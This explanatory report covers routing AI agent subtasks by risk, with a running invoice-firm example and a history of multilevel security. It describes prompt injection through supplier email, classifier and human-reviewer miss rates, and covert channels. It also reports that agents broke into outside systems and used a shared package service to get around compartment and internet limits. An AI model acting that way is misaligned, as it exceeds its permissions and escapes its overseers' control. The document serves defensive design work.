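# Routing subtasks to agents of differing trust levels according to risk

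## What it means to route work by risk

An AI system that routes work by risk rates each piece of a job by the harm it could do and uses that rating to choose who carries it out. For example, any available agent may look up an order number, but a change to a supplier's bank account may go to a well-tested agent, to an agent that can prepare the change but not make it, or to a person.

### The parts of such a system

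An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a step, takes it, and uses the result to decide on the next. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer has fixed the order of the steps beforehand. The model only produces text. To affect anything outside, it issues a tool call, a structured request such as "send this email" or "look up this supplier", which ordinary software then carries out. The request has no outside effect until the software acts on it, so the tool call is the natural place for a check.

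Large jobs are often split among several agents. An orchestrator breaks a task into subtasks, assigns them and combines the results. An executor carries out a subtask, and can be an agent, a model, a plain program or a person. A router decides which executor gets each subtask. It places the subtask in a risk tier based on the harm the subtask could do, then compares that tier with the trust level of each available executor, which is how far the system relies on that executor not to cause harm.

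Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses a simple version of risk-based routing. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of tool calls. The agent can read and search files without approval. It can also edit files inside the project folder without approval, because the programmer can review the edits later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go first to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks each one. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and calls in a person. The same agent does the work in every tier, but the approval required differs.

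Many systems already route work for reasons other than risk. *Building effective agents* recommends sending refund requests and technical questions to different processes, and easy questions to smaller, cheaper models. But difficulty is a poor guide to risk. Changing a supplier's account number is among the easiest jobs in an accounts department and also among the most dangerous, yet a router designed only to save money would give it to the cheapest model. Reconciling a year of ledger entries is hard, but it is fairly safe for an agent that can only read the entries and report to the accountant.

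### Four agents and an invoice

A firm might use four agents to handle supplier invoices. A mail agent reads incoming email and picks out the invoices. An extraction agent pulls the amount and bank details from each attachment. A ledger agent checks the firm's confidential ledger to confirm that it ordered the goods and still owes the money. A payment agent sends the payments and changes payee records, which hold the names and account numbers of everyone the firm pays.

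Similar products are on sale. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent that watches a mailbox, extracts data from invoices, matches each one to a known vendor and drafts the accounting entry. Unlike the imaginary firm's payment agent, it cannot pay invoices. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* classes creating a vendor and turning a draft into a purchase invoice as high-risk actions, and a person must approve both. A new vendor also stays blocked until someone unblocks it, usually after calling the vendor's finance department. The product has no anomaly detection, so the reviewer has to notice when an invoice looks odd.

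Almost anything could go wrong at the mail agent, since anyone can write to it. An email may be forged, or it may contain text meant for the agent rather than the staff. Microsoft recommends keeping the monitored mailbox internal, so that an employee sees each invoice before the agent does. The extraction agent handles the same outside material and can also misread a digit, which is enough to send money to a stranger. The ledger agent has access to the prices the firm pays every supplier, and if those appear in a reply to a competitor, the leak can't be undone. The payment agent is affected by every mistake made before it, so it can follow its instructions perfectly and still pay a criminal.

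Criminals can commit this kind of fraud without AI. The FBI puts 2025 losses from business email compromise, in which criminals imitate or take over a business email account to divert payments, at $3 billion. Agents give criminals new ways to commit it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical case much like that of the invoice firm. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and so gains the agent's power to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a legitimate agent took every action they record.

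The agencies recommend agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the invoice firm's use of them. But they also set approval rules for high-stakes actions by agents in the same document, so they presumably expect some organizations not to follow this advice.

### Four sources of danger

These failures arise from four dangers: a user with bad intent, planted text that hijacks an agent, an agent that makes mistakes or oversteps, and a leak of confidential data. The right executor for guarding against one can be the worst for another.

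Suppose a clerk asks the agents to produce false invoices good enough to pass the firm's own checks. Nothing has hijacked the agents and they make no mistakes. The better they are at the work, the better the forgery. If the router suspects the clerk but is not sure enough to refuse, it should pick a less capable executor, whose help is worth less to a fraudster. (A patient clerk may split the request into pieces that each look innocent, which makes the suspicion harder to form.)

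Using a less capable model reduces risk only when the harm takes skill. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. A much weaker model with the same permissions would have deleted the logs just as thoroughly. When access alone is enough to cause harm, the router has to find an executor with less access.

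An agent's access also limits the harm that a prompt injection can do. In this attack, someone hides text in a web page, file or message, and an agent that reads it obeys it as an instruction. This can happen even when the user is honest and the agent is excellent. The remedy is to use an agent with few permissions, such as a mail agent that can read and summarise but cannot make payments, edit records or send anything out. An attacker who hijacks it can produce a false summary, which can still mislead the next agent but cannot move money by itself.

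Some models now resist such tricks very well, but a persistent attacker may still get past them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with ten attempts at each of 72 injection scenarios. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode. However, the attacks had been tuned on an older Claude model, and a criminal who can write to the firm's mailbox every day for a year can tune them on the model the firm uses. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that persistent attackers have kept getting past defences of this kind. A resistant model is worth having, but the mail agent doesn't need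 to pay anyone, so the firm loses almost nothing by removing its power to do so.

Agents also do damage by mistake. Anthropic describes an incident in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have been someone else's. The invoice firm could lose money the same way, by paying the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names. To prevent such mistakes, the router should look for a more reliable executor, such as a better-tested agent, a person, or a plain program that compares account numbers digit by digit. The weak model that was a sensible choice in the case of the crooked clerk would make these mistakes more likely.

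Reliability has to mean more than skill, though, because a skilled agent can still overstep badly. Anthropic distinguishes honest mistakes from overeagerness, in which an agent understands the goal but goes beyond what the user would approve, for instance by using a password it found. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses a case in which OpenAI's agents, with no outside attacker directing them, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The agents were working on internal evaluations with some safeguards switched off.

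Leaks can follow from any of these causes, but they need separate treatment because they can also happen when every step is correct. Suppose the ledger agent correctly reports that the firm pays a rival supplier 12% less, and the mail agent includes that figure in its reply to a price query. Neither agent broke a rule or misunderstood its task, so a more accurate model would not have prevented the leak. The risk depends on what an executor has seen and whom it can write to. This job needs an executor that may read the ledger but has no channel to the outside, and that returns only "owed" or "not owed". Military computing has long dealt with this problem as multilevel security, the handling of information of several secrecy grades on one system used by people with different clearances.

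A single risk score hides these differences. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, propose to permit an action only when trust sufficiently outweighs risk:

(T_B × T_I) / R ≥ θ

T_B is trust in the information the agent is acting on, T_I is trust in the plan it has formed, R is the destructiveness of the action, and θ is a safety margin. The action runs if the ratio is above a high threshold, needs a person's confirmation if the ratio is between that threshold and a lower one, and is refused if the ratio is below the lower one. The formula rightly gives a payment more scrutiny when the account number comes from a stranger's email than when it comes from a signed contract. But the ratio is the same whether T_B is 0.5 and T_I is 1 or the other way around, and the two cases need different remedies. Doubtful information calls for an executor without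 powers, while a doubtful plan calls for a more reliable executor. The ratio can therefore determine whether an action goes ahead, but choosing the executor also requires checking which term was low.

### Trusted, trustworthy and confined

Security engineers call a component trusted if its failure would break the system's security, whether or not anyone had good reason to rely on it. In ordinary English, calling a friend trusted usually implies that the friend deserves it. The blog Financial Cryptography repeats a definition that the security writer Bruce Schneier got from an intelligence contact: a trusted system is one that can break your security.

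NIST, the American standards institute, defines "trustworthy" as worthy of being trusted to meet whatever critical requirements apply. Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook, calls a system trustworthy if it does what its users expect, does nothing they do not expect, and gives them a compelling basis for believing both. The invoice firm's payment agent became trusted when the firm connected it to the bank, but the connection did not make it trustworthy. A trust level records only how far the system relies on an executor, so a high level may be a mistake.

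Shi and colleagues argue that no general method can check an agent thoroughly enough for the firm to be certain whether it will attempt a forbidden action. For any computer program, someone could build an agent that simulates the program and performs a forbidden action if, and only if, the program finishes. A perfect checker of agents could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved no general method can do. This result rules out a checker that works for every possible agent, but the firm could still have good evidence about a particular one. The result also concerns what an agent will attempt, and the firm need not predict an attempt that it can block.

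Confinement blocks actions by limiting what an executor can read, change or send, whatever it tries to do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies this idea strictly. It treats the model as untrusted, puts the checks outside it, and does not count a forbidden action as a violation if the checks stop it in time, regardless of whether the attempt came from a planted instruction, an error or a goal of the agent's own.

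Confining agents does not remove the need for trust. A payment agent that can pay the right supplier can usually pay a wrong one, and no limit that still lets it do its job will remove every chance of misuse. The limits also need machinery to enforce them. That machinery is then trusted in the engineers' sense, meaning that the firm relies on it whether or not it is trustworthy. In the OpenAI case, the firm relied on a shared service for fetching software packages that was not trustworthy. Agents in supposedly separate compartments used it to communicate with each other and to get around the limits on their internet access.

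A firm can still reduce what it has to trust by following the rule of least privilege, which limits each executor to the access its subtask needs. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. In the invoice firm, the extraction agent needs one attachment and no internet connection. The payment agent needs permission to pay one invoice, up to the amount owed, to an account already on record. It does not need permission to change that record. If a different executor makes such changes, a hijacked payment agent cannot enter a criminal's account number and then pay into it.

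### Missed dangers and false alarms

When a component sorts dangerous items from harmless ones, its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous items it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it blocks or escalates. Lowering one rate tends to raise the other. In Claude Code's classifier, for example, a quick first pass instructed to err on the side of blocking missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. When Anthropic added a slower second check of the actions the first pass had flagged, the false-positive rate fell to 0.4% and the false-negative rate rose to 17%.

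That 17% comes from only 52 real cases, about nine of which the classifier missed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but took something the user had said as permission for more than it covered.

A low false-alarm rate can also mislead when dangerous steps are rare. Suppose the invoice firm's agents take 10,000 steps a month and ten of them are dangerous. At the full classifier's rates, the firm would catch about eight of the ten and block about 40 harmless steps. Five out of six alarms would be false, so reviewers would soon expect each new alarm to be false.

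High-risk requests are usually sent to a person, so it matters how often people miss dangerous ones. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid software testers by replacing one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so people with more to lose might well do better. The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after fifty or more requests. People have error rates like any other executor, and those rates depend on how many requests the router sends them. Anthropic still advises human review for high-stakes changes to live systems, which is consistent with the experiment so long as such requests are few.

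The Australian Signals Directorate says the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which requests reach a person. Microsoft's invoice product follows this advice only in part. It always requires approval for its two high-risk actions, but the agent asks for help with an unclear vendor match only when its own confidence is low, so it will not ask when it is confident but wrong.

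## What multilevel security taught about separating levels

Multilevel security began with the inconvenience of keeping each classification level on a separate computer. In the 1960s, Paul Karger of the US Air Force had to log off a Confidential computer, walk to another hut, show a pass to an armed guard and log on to a Secret computer more than a dozen times a day. One computer for both levels would have saved him the walk, provided that no program on it could carry secrets from one level to the other. Between about 1980 and 2005, the US Defense Department spent several billion dollars researching how to prevent such leaks. The invoice firm has a small version of the same problem because its ledger agent and mail agent work on the same invoice, but the ledger's contents must not end up in the mail.

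### No reading up, no writing down

American military documents carry a classification, from Unclassified through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret, and people hold clearances on the same scale. Some documents also carry codewords for a particular operation or source, and a reader must hold every codeword on the document. A full label is a level plus a set of codewords.

One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and it has all of the other's codewords. Some pairs have no ranking. For example, neither plain Top Secret nor Secret Crypto dominates the other, because the first lacks the codeword and the second has a lower level. But every pair has a lowest label that dominates both (here Top Secret Crypto) and a highest label that both dominate (here plain Secret). Mathematicians call an ordering with this property a lattice, and Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure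 Information Flow* (1976) applied it to the movement of information through programs. In Denning's model, information may flow from x to y only if y's label dominates x's.

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, set out to define "security" and "compromise" precisely enough to prove results about a computer. The model that bears their names puts two conditions on a program s and a file o, where L gives the label of each and ≥ means "dominates":

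- No reading up: s may read o only if L(s) ≥ L(o).
- No writing down: s may write to o only if L(o) ≥ L(s).

The reading rule copies the practice for paper documents. The writing rule was new, and Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* traces it to the fear of Trojan horses. Someone without a clearance could leave a useful program where an administrator with a Secret clearance will run it. The program then has the administrator's access, so it can read secret files and copy them to a place where its author can collect them. A ban on reading up doesn't prevent this, because the administrator is entitled to read those files.

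With both rules in force, a program s that reads file a and writes to file b must satisfy L(a) ≤ L(s) ≤ L(b). Information therefore never moves to a lower level, however many programs it passes through. The argument holds whatever the program does and whatever its author intended, which is why it still interests people who work with agents.

Multilevel security systems restrict people less than programs. *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)* (Neumann, 2024) collects comments from engineers who built such systems. One of them, Tom Van Vleck, points out that an official can read a secret, log out, log back in as Unclassified and type the secret from memory. The military relies on vetting to prevent that.

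### The same rules upside down

Bell and LaPadula's rules allow anything to travel from lower levels to higher ones, including malicious code. In 1983 Fred Cohen penetrated a supposedly multilevel secure system with a virus that had taken eight hours to write. The rules protect only secrecy, and a firm that pays invoices has at least as much reason to worry about integrity, meaning whether its records are correct and who could have altered them.

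Ken Biba's report for the MITRE Corporation, MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), dealt with integrity by reversing both rules. If I gives the integrity label of a program or file, then:

- No reading down: s may read o only if I(o) ≥ I(s).
- No writing up: s may write to o only if I(s) ≥ I(o).

In a hospital heart monitor, for example, ordinary users may read the calibration data but not change them, while the technician's calibration program may write to the part of the machine that ordinary users work in. Biba also described a less strict version, the low-water mark, in which a program may read unreliable data, but its integrity label then drops to the level of that data.

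To apply both models to the invoice firm, suppose it has two levels of secrecy, Public and Confidential, and two of integrity, Unverified and Verified. A supplier's email is Public and Unverified, and so is the mail agent that reads it. The ledger and the payee records are Confidential and Verified, and so are the ledger agent and the payment agent.

| Flow | Secrecy rules | Integrity rules |
|---|---|---|
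| Invoice details from the mail agent to the ledger agent | allow | forbid |
| Ledger prices from the ledger agent to the mail agent | forbid | allow |
| Account number from the payee record to the payment agent | allow | allow |

Together, the two models stop information from passing between the mail side and the ledger side in either direction. As a result, the firm can't check an invoice against its ledger or tell a supplier whether it will pay.

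The lattice does show where information from the email and the ledger can be combined. With S for secrecy and I for integrity, information may flow from x to y only if S(x) ≤ S(y) and I(x) ≥ I(y). The only label here that both the email and the ledger can flow to is Confidential and Unverified. An agent with that label may compare the invoice with the ledger, but its conclusion is too secret for the mail agent and too unreliable for the payment agent. The firm therefore needs two exceptions: a check that verifies the conclusion before the payment agent acts on it, and a filter that reduces it to "owed" or "not owed" before the mail agent receives it. The rules show where these exceptions are needed, but the firm has to judge whether each one is safe.

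This requires two separate labels. Ray (2018), in lecture notes from Colorado State University, shows that if a single label stands for both secrecy and integrity, the two models together allow no flow between classes. Even with separate labels, Neumann recalls, rigorously enforcing both models tended to break most existing applications. Windows adopted only part of Biba's scheme, leaving out the ban on reading down. It gives the browser and its downloads a low integrity label and stops them from writing to ordinary files, but by default the browser can read most of the machine. Malware that gets into the browser therefore has trouble altering the system but much less trouble stealing the user's data.

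Integrity has a further difficulty that secrecy doesn't. Purdue University's lecture notes *Integrity* point out that a program must read a secret to leak it, but can introduce bad data without reading any. An extraction agent can misread one digit of an account number while obeying every rule above. Labels can keep unreliable sources away from the agent, but the firm still has to rely on it to copy correctly.

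### What the access rules miss

Information can also pass without any agent reading or writing a forbidden file. Suppose the ledger agent creates a confidential file called "Harcourt dispute". Later the mail agent, which isn't allowed to see that file, tries to create one with the same name, and the operating system refuses because the name is taken. The refusal reveals to the mail agent that the firm has a dispute with Harcourt.

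Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed a definition that covers such cases. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second group can see. To state this exactly, let w be any sequence of commands given to the system, and let P(w) be the same sequence with the first group's commands struck out. The first group does not interfere with a user u if, for every possible w,

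out(u, w) = out(u, P(w))

where out is whatever the system shows to u at the end of the sequence. In the Harcourt case, the mail agent sees "name taken" when the ledger agent's command is in the sequence and "file created" when it is not. The two outputs differ, so the ledger agent interferes with the mail agent. An error message, a missing row in a table or a changed total would fail the test in the same way.

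Passing the test can require the system to mislead people. If a secret cargo is already on a ship, a clerk with a low clearance may see an empty ship and try to load it. The American practice is to give such clerks a cover story, such as that the ship is carrying engine spares to Cyprus. The British practice is to answer "classified", which is simpler but reveals that something is hidden. A cover story can still cause problems, since a clerk who believes the ship is going to Cyprus may try to add a container.

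Strict noninterference would also forbid disclosures that the invoice firm wants to make. Removing the ledger agent's commands would remove the word "owed" from the reply to the supplier, so the reply fails the test and the firm's policy has to permit it explicitly. Goguen and Meseguer allowed such exceptions, but they objected to the usual practice of declaring a program "trusted" and letting it break the rules. They thought it unnecessarily dangerous to let a program take arbitrary actions, and wanted a precise policy for each trusted program, with a proof that the program followed it. Their definition of noninterference does not cover what a user could infer by combining permitted facts.

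### Leaks through the side door

The name collision is an example of a wider problem that Lampson described in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer runs someone else's program, which Lampson calls a service, on confidential data and wants to be sure that the service can't pass the data to the service's owner. The invoice firm would be in this position if it rented its extraction agent from a vendor. Lampson notes that a service that does its job badly leaves wrong answers as evidence, but the customer will usually see no sign of a leak.

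Some of the routes Lampson lists are obvious, such as writing to a file that the owner can read, or remembering the data until the owner next calls. Others are less obvious: the owner has to receive a bill, so the service can encode a few bits of the customer's data in the amount. The service can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, and another program can detect the signal from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for communication at all. Later writers also use the term for hidden signals through shared storage.

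Lampson first requires that the confined program keep no memory from one call to the next. If it also never calls another program, it can't leak, but it can hardly do anything useful. The more practical rule is that any program it calls must be trusted or confined too. The customer must determine in advance what outsiders will observe of the bill and the load on the machine, and the operating system must make the program conform, even if that means slowing it down. Enforcing this can take a lot of computing resources. According to a Purdue University lecture, a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner concluded that designers could close the leaks through storage and the bill with little overhead, but that closing covert channels seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty.

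Good engineering doesn't eliminate covert channels, which *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. The US Naval Research Laboratory encountered one when it built the Pump, a device that sends data from a low system to a high one. Reliable delivery requires the high system to acknowledge each message, and the timing of the acknowledgements can carry information back down. The laboratory limited this leak by buffering the messages and adding random delays to the acknowledgements.

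Designers could not eliminate these channels, so they tried to slow them, and the Defense Department's target was about one bit per second. Whether that is slow enough depends on the size of the secret. At that rate, a satellite photograph would leak far too slowly to be worth stealing, but a 128-bit encryption key would leak in about two minutes. In the invoice firm, a list of 1,000 prices at 20 bits each would take five and a half hours, and an eight-digit account number would take under half a minute. Van Vleck argues in Neumann's report that the only valid limit for timing channels is zero, because a single bit can reveal, for example, whether a particular person ever spoke to a grand jury.

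### A number for the gap between users and data

If no system separates levels perfectly, someone has to decide how good a system must be before it may hold a given mixture of data and users. The Defense Department's answer came in two documents. The Orange Book graded computer systems in classes that ran upwards from C1 and C2 through B1, B2 and B3 to A1. Systems in the B classes had to label data and enforce rules on the labels, B2 added a search for covert channels, and A1 required a formal specification. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985), known as the Yellow Book, then prescribed the minimum class for each situation, using a risk index:

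Risk index = Rmax − Rmin

Rmax is the rating of the most sensitive data on the system, and Rmin is the rating of its least-cleared user.

| Rating | Least-cleared user | Most sensitive data, without codewords |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uncleared | Unclassified |
| 1 | Uncleared, but authorised to see sensitive unclassified data | Sensitive but unclassified |
| 2 | Confidential | Confidential |
| 3 | Secret | Secret |
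| 4 | Top Secret, ordinary background investigation | (none) |
| 5 | Top Secret, special background investigation | Top Secret |

Categories, the document's term for codewords, can raise either rating as far as 7. Top Secret data is rated two points above Secret data instead of one because its loss does "exceptionally grave" damage, while the loss of Secret data does only "serious" damage. If every user's clearance covers the data, the index is 0, or 1 if some users lack authorisation for a category on the system.

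The required class also depends on who wrote the software. An environment is closed if the developers hold adequate clearances and if controls on changes keep malicious code out; otherwise it is open.

| Risk index | Minimum class, open environment | Minimum class, closed environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every user cleared for everything) | C2 | C2 |
| 1 | B1 | B1 |
| 2 | B2 | B2 |
| 3 | B3 | B2 |
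| 4 | A1 | B3 |
| 5 to 7 | beyond current technology | beyond current technology |

A system that holds Top Secret data without codewords, and whose least-cleared user has a Secret clearance, has an index of 5 − 3 = 2 and must reach at least class B2. Adding a user with only a Confidential clearance raises the index to 3, and an open environment then needs B3. Adding an uncleared user raises it to 5. No class is sufficient at that level, so the document requires physical, personnel or administrative measures on top of the technical ones.

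The index depends only on the least-cleared user and the most sensitive data, so one outsider can set the requirement for a system used by a thousand colleagues. Users include anyone who sends input to the system or receives output from it, unless a responsible person reliably reviews that material for classification. By that definition, the invoice firm's suppliers are users of its system. Financial data rate at least 1 and an uncleared supplier rates 0, so the index is 1 and the firm would need a B1 system. It is sensible to count strangers who write to the mailbox as users. But the index measures only the danger of disclosure, so it would be the same even if the payment agent could empty the firm's bank account.

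The last row of the table is still worth copying. A scheme for matching executors to risks needs to include the result that no available executor is acceptable, and the DoD Computer Security Center gave that result for three of its eight index values. The index applied to one system at a time, and connecting two approved systems could create a wider gap than either was allowed. According to Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005), the US government no longer uses the classes, and the NIST Risk Management Framework has replaced the approval process they belonged to.

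### Labels that only went up

Bell and LaPadula's two rules don't specify who may change a label. John McLean showed the problem with a hypothetical design called System Z, which obeys both rules but lets any user ask the administrator to declassify any file temporarily, so everyone can read everything. Bell replied that changing labels wasn't a valid operation in the model, and McLean answered that the model didn't explicitly exclude it. Designers settled the matter by adding a condition called tranquility. Strong tranquility means labels never change while the system runs, and weak tranquility means they never change in a way that violates the stated policy.

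Most designers wanted the weak form because, under least privilege, a program should start with a low label even if its user has a Top Secret clearance, and should rise only when it opens something more sensitive. Engineers call this the high-water mark, because the label stays at the highest level the program has reached. *Security Engineering* gives the example of a program that has read files marked Secret and Crypto, and so marks everything it writes Secret Crypto, including temporary copies of other files. If it then opens a file marked Top Secret Daffodil, it marks all its later output Top Secret Crypto Daffodil.

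Each of these steps is correct, but together they label nearly everything so highly that almost nobody is cleared to read it. Programs can also lose access to a file while using it because their own label has risen, and most application software had to be rewritten to cope with that. Labels can drift upward even without computers. *Security Engineering* describes how an unclassified American document automatically became Restricted when it reached Britain, and Confidential when the British sent it back.

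This would happen at the invoice firm on the first morning. Once a mail agent opens a confidential price list to answer a question, its own level rises to Confidential, and it can no longer write to a supplier about anything.

### Programs above the rules

People exempted programs from the rules to get work done. The standard example is an intelligence analyst who needs to cut a Top Secret report down to a Secret one. The word processor has to read at one level and write at a lower level, which the rules forbid, so the system must treat it as trusted. The same is true of any program that has collected too many labels to work otherwise. Each exemption adds to the trusted software, which was supposed to be small enough to check thoroughly.

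Lipner, who spent much of his career on multilevel systems, explains in Neumann's report that a user who wanted to send a less classified reply to a more classified email had to declassify the reply through a laborious procedure. Engineers at an Air Force data centre made this easier by extending the mail program, which gave more code the power to leak secrets. At the time, Lipner doubted the claim that the added risk was small.

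The experts in charge of security also made exceptions for themselves. The National Security Agency evaluated vendors' security products on a system called Dockmaster, which had a separate category for each vendor. The evaluation managers wanted to follow every evaluation from a single session, so the site created a super-category, called extend_high, that included all the others. Someone using it could read across all the vendors but write only at the extend_high level. Neumann calls it "a terrible compromise". According to Van Vleck, the people who added it did not discuss it with the system's designers, whom the manufacturer had laid off years before.

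Johnson's (1994) report for the National Computer Security Center, *Use of the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, found similar habits in military systems generally. Reviews often listed many deficiencies, and the responsible officials accepted the risks because repairs were expensive and the system was needed immediately. In a crisis such as the Gulf War, security came second to the mission and might be given up for it.

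These problems mattered more because no program could reliably decide what was safe to release. That decision depends on what a document means, and the label records only where it has been. An analyst may need to paste part of a Top Secret satellite photograph into a Secret briefing for commanders in the field. Even if the picture looks harmless, malicious software may have hidden other data in it. One defence is to turn the document into a plain image, which removes some hiding places, and to log it so that someone can trace it later. Neither step stops the release of a sentence that gives away a source. Steven Bellovin, a security researcher, tried to build a multilevel system for sensitive data at AT&T about 25 years ago. He gave up because it needed guard programs "all over the place" to move material between levels, and he had no assurance that they would be correct. In Neumann's report,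 Bellovin compares security structures to walls and doors, and says that engineers are fairly good at building the walls but that the doors cause the trouble.

### Back to one machine per level

Most governments eventually went back to something like Karger's huts. Most of their systems now run at what the military calls system high, where every user is cleared for everything on the machine and all output carries the highest label until a person has reviewed it. The United States keeps separate networks for Unclassified, Secret and Top Secret material. Multilevel security is now used mainly between networks, in mail filters and in one-way links that let data move up but not down.

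Cheap hardware did much to end the sharing of one computer between security levels. Sharing was worth a great deal of trouble when computers were very expensive, but it stopped making sense once a second computer cost less than the software needed to share one securely. Lipner led a multilevel project at Digital Equipment that got most of the way through A1 certification, but he cancelled it because too few customers wanted to buy the product.

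The Royal Air Force spent ten years and £500 million on a system to manage supplies at 80 bases, with a Restricted level for things like jet fuel and boot polish and a Secret level for special stores such as nuclear bombs. The builders used two databases with a one-way link between them. After the Cold War the classification rules relaxed, and almost everything still Secret turned out to be static material such as operating manuals, which the air force put on a CD and locked in a safe.

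Running at system high means that people need high clearances even for routine work, and anyone inside can reach a lot. After the attacks of September 2001, American intelligence agencies relaxed many of their internal barriers so that analysts could share information. This also exposed the agencies to leaks such as Edward Snowden's.

### Agents as readers that mix everything

The worst problems in this record are more severe for language models. A model produces each word of its output from everything in its context, which is all the text it has been given, whether that is the user's instructions, a supplier's email or an extract from the ledger. Denning's lattice work led to tools that check how information flows through an ordinary program by examining its code, but a model has no comparable code to examine. If it has read the ledger, nobody can generally show that a given sentence in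 its output was not influenced by the ledger. The only safe label for that sentence is the one that dominates everything the model has read, so an agent that has seen both the email and the ledger is Confidential and Unverified from then on. Ordinary programs rose to the high-water mark over a day's work, but an agent can reach it in one step. Telling the agent to leave the prices out of its reply may well work most of the time, but it doesn't change the label.

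Mixing instructions with data also makes Biba's ban on reading down more important for agents than for ordinary software. An accounts program that reads a false invoice gets a wrong number, but an agent may also take instructions from it. Microsoft could leave the rule out of Windows and still have a useful product, but for an agent that can make payments, it is probably the rule to keep. Enforcing it requires a separate mechanism to track labels on all the data the agent handles.

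Security clearances are a poor model for deciding how far to trust an AI agent. An official with a clearance has a history that investigators can check and a career to lose, and reading a letter doesn't normally change the official's loyalties. A firm can test an agent thoroughly and may still learn little about what it will do after reading an email written to take control of it. The Yellow Book's closest equivalent to this situation is the open environment, where unvetted people may have helped write the code.

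Separation is much easier with agents than it was with people and mainframes. The firm can start one copy of an agent for the mail and another for the ledger, give each a single label, and delete both when the invoice is done. This comes close to meeting Lampson's demand for a program without memory, which no human clerk could meet. Governments settled on the same arrangement after decades of trying to share machines, and it costs very little to run with software agents. A firm loses this advantage if it gives its agents a long-term memory shared across tasks.

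Controlling what passes between levels is still the hard part. If the matching agent may return only "owed" or "not owed", each answer carries at most one bit out of the ledger, apart from covert channels such as response time. If the agent may return a paragraph of explanation, its wording and figures can carry out any information that fits, and a filter that looks for account numbers will miss most of it.

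## How the risk of a task is judged

The labels of multilevel security record only how secret a piece of data is and how reliable its source is. Before a router can put a subtask such as a payment in a risk tier, it also needs evidence of how large the payment is, whether the firm could get the money back, and whether anyone asked for it.

### What a rating can rest on

The topic of a request is the easiest thing to rate. A classifier can look for subjects such as weapons or fraud, which works when the subject itself is dangerous but not when an ordinary request involves a dangerous step. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which a user asks for something routine, such as deploying a project, and the tool that does it also destroys a file nobody mentioned. Qwen3Guard, a model that checks text against a fixed list of unsafe categories, blocked none of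 them. At the invoice firm, a request to update Harcourt's bank details has the same topic whether it comes from Harcourt or from a thief.

A rating can also depend on the data involved. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, rates tools by what they do, how sensitive their data is, and whether their effects reach beyond the user's own files and accounts. The first two are rated separately because an action that changes nothing, such as reading a bank statement, can still expose private information. Yan had a language model assign the ratings from each tool's name and description, then simulated users who had forbidden a whole category of action. About 14% of the tools in a forbidden category were still allowed. Rating each tool once takes little work, but the rating covers only what the tool can do in general, so a payment to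 Harcourt gets the same rating as a payment to a stranger.

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, a method for measuring how much unneeded access a defence leaves open, rate each call by whether its effect can be undone and how far it reaches. Calls that the task needs have a weight of zero. The rest fall into four tiers:

| Tier | Kind of call | Weight | Example at the invoice firm |
|---|---|---|---|
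| H1 | Reversible read or draft that affects only the user | 1 | Open an old invoice |
| H2 | Reversible action that affects someone else | 3 | Put a supplier's next payment on hold |
| H3 | Irreversible action that affects only the user | 9 | Delete the only copy of a report |
| H4 | Irreversible action that affects someone else or moves money | 27 | Pay an unknown account |

The weights are judgment calls, but they matter less than the order of the tiers. When Sharma and colleagues tried five other sets of weights, their ranking of the defences stayed broadly the same, and it changed most when every tier counted equally. A weakness for the invoice firm is that reading the confidential ledger would fall into H1, because a read changes nothing. If the same agent can also write to suppliers, it can leak the ledger, and a leak can't be undone, so the sensitivity of the data still needs its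 own rating.

Irreversible steps seem to be rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's model Claude rated 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents and judged 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude also scored each call's risk from 1 to 10. Showing patients' medical records averaged 4.4, while trading cryptocurrency for profit with little supervision averaged 2.2. Some of those trades may have been simulations, but Anthropic had no way to check.

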